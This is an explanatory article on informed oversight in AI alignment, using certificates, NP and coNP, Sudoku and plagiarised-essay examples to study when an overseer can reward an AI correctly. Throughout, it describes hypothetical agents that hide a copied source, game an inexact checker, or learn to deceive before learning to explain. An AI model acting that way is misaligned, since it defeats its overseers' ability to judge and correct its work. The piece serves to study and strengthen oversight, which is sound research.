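# Informed oversight as a checking problem: which properties of an AI's output have short proofs

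## The agent, the overseer and the idea of a certificate

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the system to raise its scores. Inaccurate scores therefore make the training worse. The problem of informed oversight arises when scores are wrong because the system learned something about its own output while producing it and the scorer did not. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem in a 2016 blog post, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, included it in a research agenda the same year.

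Doing a task is often easier than checking it. Complexity theorists, who measure how much computation a problem requires, have studied the gap between doing and checking for about fifty years. One of their basic notions is the certificate, a short string that lets a checker with limited computing power confirm a claim quickly. Whether an overseer can reward an AI correctly depends a good deal on whether such certificates exist and who has them.

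### Christiano's problem

The agent A is the AI in training. It receives an input x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer B is a trusted person or system that looks at x and y and gives A a reward, B(x, y). The reward is supposed to track a true value, U(x, y), which is how good y really is for the overseer's purposes. B would like to use U itself as the reward but can base the reward only on what it can work out. Training then searches for a version of A that gets high rewards. The aim is for A to end up maximising U(x, A(x)) "to the best of A's ability", a phrase from Christiano's post that William Saunders quotes in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*.

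By that standard, oversight fails if A could have written a better novel, had the information to tell the two apart, and wrote the worse one because it would earn the same reward. Oversight has not failed if A writes a dull novel because it can't write a better one.

Christiano assumes that B is more capable overall than A, although people usually worry about AI that outstrips its overseers. The assumption comes from iterated amplification, his plan for training strong systems, in which many calls to the current AI make up the overseer of the next one. If oversight can fail even when the overseer is more capable, then extra intelligence alone will not fix it.

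### Why a stronger overseer seems to be enough

Suppose B pays its honest estimate of the value, so that B(x, y) is the expected value of U(x, y) given everything B knows. A picks the output with the highest payment that A can foresee. Now suppose that B knows everything A knows, and perhaps more. A standard rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations, then gives

E[ B(x, y) | what A knows ] = E[ U(x, y) | what A knows ].

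A's best guess at B's estimate equals A's best guess at the truth. B will still make mistakes, possibly large ones, but A cannot predict their direction, because B would have had any hint that A had and would already have corrected for it. For A, pursuing the reward is therefore the same as pursuing the true value. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the condition as B's reward being an "efficient estimate" of U relative to A.

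An apprentice electrician wires a house while a master watches the whole job. The master knows the trade better than the apprentice does. He may disagree with her verdict on a joint, but he would gain nothing by trying to trick her, because he knows nothing about the joint that she doesn't.

### Where the argument breaks

The argument works only if B knows everything A knows, which doesn't follow from B being smarter than A. As jessicat puts it, A "may think thoughts B does not in the course of selecting y". Any output has far too many facts about it for B to check them all, while A has already come across the relevant one in producing it.

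Suppose the master arrives after the plasterer has covered the joints. A sound wall is worth 1, a wall with a bad joint is worth 0, and in her experience one wall in fifty has a bad joint. She can't tell which walls these are, so she pays 0.98 for every wall, which equals their average value. But the apprentice knows when a particular wall is worth 0, and he still gets 0.98 for it. If good joints take him an extra hour, he has no reason to make them. As the share of bad walls rises, she lowers the payment to match. Her estimates remain accurate on average, but he still has no incentive to make good joints because she pays the same for both kinds of wall.

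This does not require malice. Training favours whatever scores well, so when a shortcut scores the same as honest work and is easier to learn, the agent will tend to learn the shortcut.

In MIRI's agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) make the same point about an AI that writes novels. The human judge may be much more intelligent than the AI and still miss plagiarism, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They also separate this problem from scalable oversight, where human feedback is expensive. In informed oversight, feedback may be cheap and plentiful, but more verdicts of the same kind would not help, because the system being judged is complex and may be deceptive. MIRI's talk for general readers, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), adds that a system much smarter than its judge might manipulate or coerce the judge into giving a high score. The assumption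 of a stronger B sets this further danger aside.

An obvious remedy is to let B see how A arrived at y. If B could follow A's computation, this would restore the missing premise. jessicat objects that B would then have to understand something about A's internal architecture, and would prefer a solution that assumes less. Christiano suggested training A to output a report along with each action to help the overseer evaluate it. Taylor et al. discuss this suggestion and see two difficulties. First, A has to benefit from writing an informative report even when the report lowers the action's score, so the two objectives conflict. Second, nobody knows what form the report should take. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but it would not help the overseer detect an offence that the designers had not thought of.

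In a note added to his post, Christiano wrote that by the end of 2016 he no longer considered informed oversight the most serious problem. His later list of priorities, *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, includes oversight as one of three main research directions and describes the existing approaches to it as "much closer to working" than those for making systems reliable in the worst case. He did not call the problem solved, and the list still includes the example of the judge who cannot easily check whether a painting is derivative.

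### Certificates, NP and coNP

A report is most useful to B when it contains something B can check without trusting A. Complexity theory describes exactly when that is possible.

Complexity theorists judge whether a computation is quick by how its number of steps grows with the size n of the question. They treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as feasible, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as hopeless for large n. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

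Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests at three tables so that no two enemies share a table. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to distribute the guests. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but every known method takes exponential time on the worst guest lists. But if a friend provides a seating plan that works, the host can check it in minutes by going through the pairs of enemies, of which there are at most 4,950. The plan is a certificate for the claim "these guests can be seated".

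A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if there is a fast checking program, and a polynomial limit on length, such that the answer is "yes" exactly when the program accepts some string within the limit. The definition requires only that this string, called a certificate, exist, not that anyone has it or could find it.

coNP reverses the roles of "yes" and "no", so every "no" answer has a short certificate. Suppose a removal firm claims that a load of boxes cannot fit into a van however the crew stacks them. One arrangement that fits refutes the claim. If the claim is true, the firm can sometimes prove it simply, for example by showing that the boxes' total volume exceeds the van's. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that covers every load that does not fit.

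The overseer's yes-or-no question is whether the output y is good enough. If that question is in NP, every good output has a positive certificate, a short proof that it is good. If it is in coNP, every bad output has a negative certificate. A question can be in both classes, only one, or neither.

Any question that a computer can answer quickly is in both NP and coNP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. These questions form the class P. Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP, but neither conjecture has been proved. The second is stronger. If P and NP were equal, NP and coNP would be equal too, so a proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ.

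Recent results on a related problem have not changed this. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP from 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's proof passed automated checks, that the company said no human mathematician had checked it, and that the proof leaves P versus NP open. Varun Kanade of Oxford, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thinks the results may bring researchers closer to resolving P versus NP but expects that they will need new approaches to do so.

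Those automated checks show how little a checker needs to understand. Lean is a program that checks a formal proof step by step and rejects any step that does not follow. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude. Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand the proof, but Lean can still check it. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Likewise, a certificate covers only the property that the overseer managed to write down, and any difference between that property and U remains.

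### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. It is like a printed telephone directory, where you can find the number for a name in seconds but have to read through the whole book to find the name for a number. Formally, a function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x), but no fast program, given f(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces f(x).

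Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, P differs from NP. The converse is not known, because P and NP could differ even if hard cases were rare and random cases were easy. Nor is the existence of one-way functions known to imply that NP differs from coNP, or the reverse. In practice, engineers rely on candidates such as SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit string.

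jessicat uses such a function, O, to build two small oversight problems. In the first, an output y is good if y = O(111x) for some string x. In the second, y is good if it does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x, and the intended behaviour is to produce a random string. To fix the sizes, let x be 100 bits long in both.

In the first problem, an honest agent picks an x and computes y from it, so it can give B the x. B can then check y with one evaluation of O instead of trying about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. In the second problem, an honest agent has drawn y at random and has no proof that it did. A dishonest agent has computed y from some x, and that x would prove the wrongdoing, but the dishonest agent is the one who holds it. The two strings look alike to B. Strictly, this requires the outputs of O to look random, which is a stronger condition than one-wayness, but cryptographers have proved that any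 one-way function can be used to build a function with that property. B might insist that A generate y by some provably random procedure, but jessicat doubts that this fix carries over to problems much different from this one.

In a comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, a reader explains the difference between the two problems. In the first, the agent can justify its answer, and an overseer can easily give it a reason to do so. In the second, there is no short proof that an output is good, only a proof that one is bad. The commenter expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, which leaves the question of how to elicit the negative ones. The claim that no short proof of goodness exists is conjectural, because the second property is in coNP, and if NP and coNP were equal, every good string would have a short certificate.

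### Interactive proofs

A checker who can ask questions can sometimes verify more than one who can only read a certificate, which is a fixed text. Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and his sister claims that their colours differ. He puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and is right half the time. A false claim therefore has about a one in a million chance of surviving twenty rounds. If she answers correctly in all twenty, he is convinced that the socks differ, though he still cannot see the difference.

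This is an interactive proof, an exchange in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier may toss coins, and there is a small chance of error. Two conditions define it. Completeness requires that, for a true claim, some prover can make the verifier accept with high probability. Soundness requires that, for a false claim, no prover has more than a small probability of making the verifier accept, whatever its strategy. Repeating the exchange can make the chance of error as small as required.

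Around 1990 computer scientists proved, without assuming any conjecture, that every question in coNP has an interactive proof for its "yes" answers. So the removal firm could, in principle, convince a customer that the boxes will not fit. But in the known general protocols even the honest prover needs exponential computation, which no trained AI will have. Debate, in which two provers argue opposite sides before a weak judge, builds on interactive proofs.

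### Oracles

Many of the properties an overseer cares about, such as whether a paragraph is fair or a painting is moving, can't be computed, so B has to ask a person. Complexity theorists call such a source an oracle. Anyone can query an oracle without being able to see how it works, and its use is measured by the number of queries.

If a hotel porter will say only whether a given room is occupied, the claim "somebody is staying here" has a short certificate, a room number that one query can confirm. The claim "the hotel is empty" has no short certificate, because a checker who accepts it after asking about all rooms but one would also accept it if a guest were in the remaining room. With room numbers of n digits there can be 10ⁿ rooms, so each extra digit makes the certificate for a guest one digit longer but can multiply the queries needed to confirm emptiness by ten.

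The hotel example proves a gap between positive and negative certificates without relying on any conjecture. The proof works because we can only query the porter. Someone who reads a program's code may find a shortcut that no amount of querying would reveal, so the example does not settle whether NP and coNP differ.

### Four questions

An overseer who wants to reward some property of an AI's outputs can ask four questions about that property. Is there a short positive certificate, which shows that a good output is good? Is there a short negative certificate, which shows that a bad output is bad? Who has the certificate? How hard is it to find for someone who doesn't have it? The answers for the two problems with the function O are as follows.

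| Question | Good means y = O(111x) for some x | Good means y ≠ O(111x) for every short x |
|---|---|---|
| Short positive certificate? | Yes, the string x | None known |
| Short negative certificate? | None known | Yes, the string x |
| Who holds it? | The honest agent | The dishonest agent |
| Cost to someone who lacks it | About 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations of O | About 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations of O |

The third question matters because an agent gains by handing over a positive certificate and loses by handing over a negative one. B can therefore refuse to pay without a positive certificate, but must get a negative one from somewhere else. The fourth question determines whether B can get it. If the search takes an afternoon, B can hire an auditor and pay for each fault found. If it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, no auditor can find the certificate at any fee, and B is back to paying the same for every wall.

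## Partial Sudoku solutions: the agent can reveal a proof that its answer is good

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid in which some cells already contain digits, called clues. The solver fills the other cells so that each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains all the digits from 1 to 9. Jessica Taylor, first author of the MIRI agenda, wrote the entry under the user name jessicat. Its first example is an agent that solves a whole puzzle and then outputs only part of its solution. The output y is good if some solution to the whole puzzle contains it.

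Suppose y consists of thirty digits that don't clash with each other or with the clues. They may still be wrong, because a misplaced digit often causes no visible clash until the grid is nearly full. A knows that its thirty digits are right because it has also filled in the other cells, which B can't see.

### Why B can't check the digits alone

A computer solves a 9 × 9 puzzle almost at once by trying digits and backing up whenever it reaches a contradiction, so B could add A's digits to the clues and see whether the new puzzle has a solution. The example therefore needs bigger grids, with n rows, n columns, n boxes and the numbers from 1 to n. B needs to know whether y can be completed, and *An analogue of Ryser's Theorem for partial Sudoku squares* (2011) poses this question for partial grids in general. Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution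 and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved that Sudoku on such grids is NP-complete. This means that the question is in NP and that a fast method for answering it would yield a fast method for every other question in NP.

B's greater ability is only a limited help, because B needs a solution that agrees with A's digits. A puzzle with few clues can have a huge number of solutions, and B may find one easily, but jessicat points out that most of B's solutions will disagree with those digits. Yato and Seta proved that deciding whether a puzzle has another solution is NP-complete even for someone who already has one, so finding one solution does not make it easy to find others. A guarantee that the puzzle has only one solution would not make B's task easy either. *Playing Games with Algorithms* cites a theorem of Valiant and Vazirani which implies that no fast method solves all such puzzles unless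 fast randomised programs can solve every problem in NP.

These results concern the worst case, so B can't tell from them whether the grids it receives will be hard. Many partial grids are easy. For instance, when A's digits form certain kinds of rectangle, B can solve n matching problems, each like pairing workers with jobs they can do, to decide in polynomial time whether the grid can be completed.

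The problem with the one-way function O, in which y is good if y = O(111x) for some 100-bit x, is easier to analyse. If outputs are 256 bits long, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are good, so a random string has at most one chance in 2¹⁵⁶ of being good. B still can't tell a random string from one that A computed as O(111x). A can create a hard case at any time by picking x at random, so the difficulty is not confined to rare cases. Without the limit on the length of x, nearly every 256-bit string would probably equal O(111x) for some x, and being good would mean very little.

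### Paying only for certified answers

In both examples A can hand over what B is missing. For the Sudoku it is the full grid, and for the function O it is x. B can therefore ask for a certificate c along with y and pay

R(y, c) = 1 if V(y, c) accepts, and 0 otherwise,

where V is a checking program.

For the Sudoku, V accepts if c contains all the clues, matches the digits A filled in in y, and has every digit exactly once in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The last test takes 27 × 9 = 243 cell readings. On an n × n grid it takes 3n², so a 100 × 100 grid needs 30,000 readings, which is trivial for a computer. For the function O, V puts 111 in front of c, applies O once and compares the result with y.

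To see how this affects A's incentives, suppose solving the puzzle takes A effort worth 0.2 in reward, guessing takes no effort, and a guess is almost never right. B used to give every output a reward of 0.5 because about half were good.

| What A does | Net gain at a flat 0.5 | Net gain under R |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle and hands over the grid | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Solves the puzzle and keeps the grid back | 0.3 | −0.2 |
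| Guesses | 0.5 | 0 |

A's best policy is guessing under the flat rate, but under R it is solving the puzzle and submitting the grid, which takes almost no extra work because A already has the grid. A bad output earns 0 whatever A attaches to it, because no certificate for it exists. A's expected reward is therefore the probability that it produces a good output and a certificate that passes, so training can raise the reward only by raising that probability.

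B does not have to trust A, understand A's architecture, or be more capable than A. A certificate can raise A's score but never lower it, so the conflict Taylor et al. saw in asking an agent to report on its own actions doesn't arise. The commenter under jessicat's entry groups the Sudoku with the problem y = O(111x) for this reason.

B also doesn't need to prove that a bad answer is bad, because under R, A gets no reward without supplying a certificate. Some bad grids are easy to refute, such as one in which two empty cells in the same row can only hold a 7. But nobody knows of a kind of short refutation that works for every bad grid, and if one existed, NP would equal coNP.

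### Good answers that A can't prove

A can reveal a certificate only if it has one in explicit form. jessicat's agent does, because it solved the whole puzzle first. A neural network trained on millions of puzzles might instead fill individual cells by recognising patterns, without ever solving the rest of the grid.

Suppose the network gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Five digits will then all be right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but a certificate that requires it to fill fifty empty cells will be right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If B rewards only certified answers, over a third of the network's good five-digit answers get no reward. If B also uses only certified answers, its users lose those good answers too, but they can be certain that the remaining answers are good.

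An agent with perfect judgement could close this gap in Sudoku. If A can tell without error whether any partial grid has a completion, it can build a certificate one cell at a time. It tries digits in the first empty cell, starting from 1, keeps the first one that leaves a grid with a completion, and then moves to the next cell. On a 9 × 9 grid this takes at most 9 × 81 = 729 judgements, a modest amount of extra work. The procedure can fail if A's judgement is good but imperfect, because one wrong judgement can spoil the grid. There is no comparable procedure for the function O, because sensing that y had the right form would not help an agent find x.

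Outside puzzles, it isn't clear how much of their knowledge AI systems will be unable to prove. Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* asks whether there is "an inherent gap" between the conclusions a system can reach and those it can convincingly justify to someone else. The explanations it describes would have to cover the alternatives to a decision and the evidence for and against it. They would be much harder to produce than a Sudoku certificate, where one grid settles the question and there is no contrary evidence to weigh.

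B might try to recover some of the lost answers by giving a smaller reward, p, for outputs without a certificate. In the example above, p has to stay below 0.8, or A will stop solving puzzles. Even then, when A can't solve a puzzle, it receives p for whatever it writes, so it has no more reason to prefer its better guesses than it did under the flat rate. If the grids are small enough for B to solve with a lot of computing power, B does better to pick a few of the uncertified outputs at random, solve their puzzles, and reward those outputs according to the result.

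R also influences what A chooses to work on. The commenter raises a similar point about schemes that reward an agent for useful information. If the agent also picks the action, it will pick actions because they are rich in information. Likewise, an agent rewarded only for certified answers will choose an answer it can prove over a better one it can't.

### The checker has to be exact

If V accepts even a few wrong certificates, training will tend to make the agent produce them. Williams (2026), in *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough*, describes a mistake students often make when they first write the rules of Sudoku as equations. Since the digits 1 to 9 add up to 45, the students require each row, column and box to add up to 45. Every correct grid meets this requirement, but so does a grid with a 5 in every cell. Clues don't prevent this, since a row that already contains a 9 and a 1 still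 adds up to 45 if the other seven cells are 5s.

An exact test has to check that no two cells in the same row, column or box match. The 27 rows, columns and boxes each contain 36 pairs of cells, or 972 in total, and Williams gets 810 after removing pairs counted twice. Checking these is more work than computing 27 sums, but still trivial for a computer.

Leaving out a check can be as bad as using a weak one. A checker that examined all 27 groups correctly but did not compare c with the clues would reward an agent that had memorised one correct grid and submitted part of it for every puzzle. With the function O, a checker that compared only the first 20 bits of O(111x) and y would accept a false certificate that A could find in about a million tries.

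If V instead rejects valid certificates of some unusual kind, A will perform worse, because it will learn to avoid answers that need them, even when those answers are the best ones.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even a perfect V does not close the gap between the property it certifies and U. A full grid proves that some solution contains A's digits, but not that the puzzle has only one solution or that this is the one its author had in mind.

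A newspaper that wants to publish a puzzle also cares a great deal that it has only one solution. Anyone can prove that a puzzle has more than one solution by showing a second one, but nobody knows a short proof of uniqueness that works for every large grid. Williams gives a way to check uniqueness by search. The search scores each possible solution against the known one, adding a point for each cell where the two differ and subtracting a point for each cell where they agree. The known solution scores −81 against itself. A solution that differs from it in d cells scores 2d − 81, so any other solution scores higher. The puzzle therefore has a unique solution exactly when the highest possible score is −81.

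A standard solver can find that maximum on a 9 × 9 grid, but on large grids every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If A only reported that the maximum is −81, B would have to repeat the search to confirm it, so the report would not be a certificate.

The function O has a similar gap. A valid x proves that y has the form O(111x), but not that A chose x at random. If A always used a string of a hundred zeros, it would produce the same y and receive full reward every time. If B wanted fresh, unpredictable strings, it would be rewarding useless output.

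### Proofs, counterexamples and routes

Formal proof is probably the real task that fits this pattern best. A writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, and B rewards A if the program accepts the proof. B still has to check that the formal statement means what the user intended, because a small mistake can make it vacuous. For example, any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is provable, because there are no such numbers. B also has to decide which theorems are worth proving. If B gives the same reward for every theorem and lets A choose, A will choose easy ones.

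Counterexamples can be even shorter. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The counterexample came from a computer search, but anyone with a calculator can check it. It shows that the conjecture is false, but not why it fails or whether a weaker version holds. An input that crashes a program is the same kind of certificate. It proves that the program has a fault, but fixing that fault doesn't prove that there are no others.

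Planning tasks also produce certificates, but usually for a weaker claim than the customer would like. If a haulage firm asks A for a delivery route of under 300 km, the route itself is the certificate, and B checks it by adding up the distances. This doesn't prove that no shorter route exists. But B can reward A more for each kilometre saved, which gives A a reason to hand over the shortest route it has found, even if neither knows how far it is from the best one.

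## Plagiarised essays: copying has a short proof, originality has no obvious one

An original essay has nothing comparable to a completed grid or a delivery route, which shows that an answer is good in some respect. Christiano's 2016 post describes an agent A that has a large library and must write original analyses of the topics it receives. Copying an analysis from the library is much less work than writing a new one. B, which scores the essays, can read only a small part of the library before scoring each one, so it may give copied and original essays the same score.

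If A copied, the book it copied from is a short proof. B can check it by comparing the book with the essay, which might take an hour. If A did not copy, no single book can prove that, because "original" is a claim about every book in the library. At an hour per book, B would need about 500 working years to check a library of a million books.

Mathematicians have run into this difficulty when checking claims that AI systems have solved open problems. A website run by Thomas Bloom lists about 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and records which are still open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions an AI solution to Problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That one document was enough to show that the AI had not solved an open problem. For Problem 728,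 a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this search and acknowledges that an earlier solution may still exist, since nobody can rule one out.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a wiki where volunteers record such cases. In 57 of them, an AI system worked with little human help and nobody has identified comparable earlier work. In another 24, somebody later identified comparable earlier work, so about 30% of the 81 apparent firsts have turned out not to be firsts. Further searches can reduce the 57 but can't prove that any of them is a first. The volunteers choose what to record and how hard to search, so the 30% is not a general rate for AI proofs.

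### Copied words and copied ideas

If "copied" means copied word for word, B doesn't need to read the whole library. You can prove that a word is missing from a dictionary by pointing to the two entries on either side of where it should be, as long as the dictionary is in alphabetical order. A sorted index of the library's phrases works the same way, so if an essay shares no long phrase with any book, there is a short proof of that.

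Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such an index for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. The data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so a search can find a phrase in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list. The system traces an average response of 458 tokens in about 4.5 seconds, on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk space for the index.

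An exact match is a poor test of plagiarism. In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the system matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Few people would call that plagiarism. A copier can also break a match by changing a word. Liu and colleagues warn, too, that a match doesn't show that the matching document influenced the output.

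Copied ideas are much harder to find. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes an AI-written research proposal that follows a published paper step by step but writes "resonance graph" where the paper has "weighted adjacency matrix". Nobody knows how to sort documents so that every paraphrase ends up next to its source. Search engines that compare meanings often come close, but a search that finds no match doesn't prove that the idea wasn't copied.

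To see how common such copying is, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Fourteen had been showcased in earlier papers, and Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36, on topics in language processing. Whenever an expert reported a direct copy or heavy borrowing, they wrote to the alleged source's authors, who confirmed the report for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). They couldn't reach the source's authors for another six, and counting these would bring the total to 36%.

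The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have inflated their scores, and the source authors lowered four scores by two points or more on a five-point scale. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had already passed the "resonance graph" proposal, but they were judging its novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source.

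### Christiano's oracle model

Christiano also gives a toy version of the problem that measures computation only by the number of queries to an oracle O. A concrete version uses 100-bit strings. A receives a 10-bit string x and must output a string y such that O(y) begins with x. But y is worthless if y = O(zxx) for some z, meaning that O produces y from a string that ends with x written twice. These worthless strings correspond to the books in the library.

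An AI has a reason to copy only if copying takes less computation than honest work. If O were completely random, O(zxx) would pass the visible test no more often than any other string, so copying would save no computation. So suppose that O is random except for a built-in shortcut that makes O(O(zxx)) begin with x for every z.

An honest agent tries random strings until one passes. Each string has about a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of passing, so the search takes about 1,000 queries. A dishonest agent picks any z and gets a passing string with one query. In both cases, B sees only y, and a single query confirms that O(y) begins with x.

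The string z would prove the cheating, since B could query O(zxx) and compare the result with y. The two copies of x take up 20 of the 100 bits, leaving 80 for z, so there are 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) possibilities. Even with a million queries, a thousand times as many as an honest agent needs, B has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of finding z, so its greater ability barely helps. An honest agent can't prove its innocence either, and about one passing string in a thousand has the forbidden form by accident.

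In this particular model, B could make copying impractical by requiring y to begin with 80 zeros. About a million strings begin that way, and about a thousand of those pass, so honest search still takes about 1,000 queries. A copier would have to try about 2⁸⁰ values of z to get a string of the right form. The nearest equivalent for essays is to set a topic that no existing book can cover, such as a novel published this morning. But A can still borrow its argument from an essay about a different novel.

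### Paying the agent to explain itself

Under Christiano's suggestion that A submit a report with each output, A would earn B + λ·Info, where B is the overseer's score for the essay, Info measures how much the overseer learns about the essay from the report, and λ is the weight on Info. A small example shows that no choice of λ removes the conflict Taylor et al. saw between the two terms.

Suppose B pays 1 for an essay it believes to be original and 0 for one it knows to be a copy. Writing an original essay takes A effort worth 0.3, while copying takes none. Info is 1 if the report reveals a source that B didn't know about, and 0 otherwise.

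| What A does | Net gain | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copies and hides the source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies and names the source | λ | 0.5 | 2 |

A does best to copy and keep quiet when λ is below 1, and to copy and confess when λ is above 1. In the second case, it will look for essays with sources worth revealing. The better of the two ways of copying always earns at least 1, so A never does better by writing an original essay.

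Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a repair in which B scores each essay before reading its report, but uses what it learned from all earlier reports, and rewards only new information. When A first discovers a way of copying that fools B, it gets the most reward, 1 + λ, by using the method and explaining it. If A tries the same method again, B recognises it and gives little reward for either the essay or the report. Since A treats each essay as a separate task, it has no reason to save the method for later.

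This works only if B can learn about more than one essay from a report. "I copied this from book 417,203" exposes only one book out of a million. A report that described how A picks books to copy, or what A's internal computation looks like when it copies, would be far more useful but harder to produce. Saunders points out that A may learn to deceive before it learns to explain the deception, and in the meantime B can't tell that anything is wrong. He also notes that training becomes harder because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once.

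### Making the penalty as large as detection is rare

In his earlier proposal, *Improbable Oversight*, Saunders accepts that B will seldom find the source and makes the penalty large enough to compensate. He takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a less certain punishment has to be more severe.

Suppose B checks each essay against ten books chosen at random from a library of a million. If A copied from one book, B finds it with probability p = 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If copying gains A an amount g and being caught costs it a penalty P, then A's expected gain from copying is

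(1 − p)g − pP.

This is negative when P is more than 99,999 times g, so a penalty of 100,000 times the gain is enough. If A merges two books and B would recognise the result only with both in front of it, p falls to about 1 in 11 billion and the penalty has to rise to match.

With penalties this large, B must almost never mistake an honest essay for a copy. Suppose an honest essay earns 1 and the penalty is 100,000. If B wrongly accuses one honest essay in 10,000, A loses an average of 10 in penalties per honest essay and does better by writing nothing. Honest writing is worthwhile only if B accuses fewer than one honest essay in 100,000. In general, when copying and honest work earn about the same, B must be less likely to condemn an honest essay than to catch a copied one.

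A may also be penalised for resembling a book it has never read. Saunders expects such an agent to write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because many more books about Shakespeare might happen to contain the same idea. He therefore considers a version in which the penalty depends on how easy the offence is to detect. A commenter on his post points out that if A thinks B might mistake its original work for a copy of a rare book, A might do better to plagiarise blatantly, which carries a smaller penalty. The reply is that A would still prefer to do nothing, so the scheme at least fails safely. A later comment proposes that B collect a "safe set" of clearly acceptable outputs and punish only outputs that look worse than the average member of the set.

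The more serious objection in the thread is that the calculation above assumes A knows the odds of being caught, while reinforcement learning adjusts A according to the rewards that actually occur. According to a comment under Saunders's post, the number of examples A needs to learn an action's average reward to within ε is roughly the variance of the reward divided by ε². Suppose undetected copying gains 1 and B sets the penalty at 200,000, so that copying loses about 1 on average. The variance is then about 400,000, and A needs about 1.6 million copied essays to learn the average to within 0.5.

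That might be feasible for a library, but it is completely infeasible in the oracle model. If B guesses one z for each output, it catches a cheat once in about 1.2 × 10²⁴ tries. At a billion tries a second, B would impose its first penalty after about 38 million years. The reader in the thread points out that when useful evidence turns up less than once in a billion samples, it won't appear in training at all, so B will train exactly the same agent as it would have without the scheme.

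One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would not need to experience the penalty, because it could work out the expected loss from a description of the rules. The reader answers that a reinforcement learning agent acquires its goals only through training, so the penalties have to occur there. B could create its own examples by choosing z, computing O(zxx) and showing A the penalty for that output. But A might learn to avoid only the kind of copying shown in the examples. Another suggestion is to let A ask B for the penalty for a particular output, which could work if A learned to ask the right questions and trust the answers.

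### Watching what the agent reads

B is much more likely to catch plagiarism if it knows where to look. A commenter under Saunders's post points out that if B had a record of every book A consulted, it could read those books, or a random selection of them. If A opened twenty books and B reads ten, B finds the source half the time, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain from copying is enough to deter it. In the oracle model, a log of A's queries would contain zxx, so B would only have to read the log.

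The log has to be complete, and A must not be able to hide the copied book by opening many others. If A opened every book in the library, B's chance of finding the copied one would fall back to 1 in 100,000. B can prevent this by limiting how many books A may open or by penalising it for each one. Saunders also suggests that B search for a book together with the place in A's memory where A used it. This would help B distinguish deliberate copying from coincidence, but only if B can interpret A's memory, which the original problem does not assume.

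A log shows what A opened, but not what A used. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which papers a model used. They had ten language models produce 45,000 research ideas, most of them based on eight papers supplied as titles and abstracts. They then removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's word-by-word predictions of the same text changed. They scored each paper's influence on four parts of the idea: its motivation, central contribution, method and test plan. In 79.3% of the ideas they traced, the highest scores for the four parts all belonged to one or two of the eight papers.

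For B, this would narrow eight possible sources to one or two. But the scores also depend on the order of the papers. Even after the researchers shuffled them, whichever paper came first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model, when an even split would give it 12.5%. Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the scores establish where an idea came from. A huge penalty based on such a score would punish many agents for the order in which their papers were listed.

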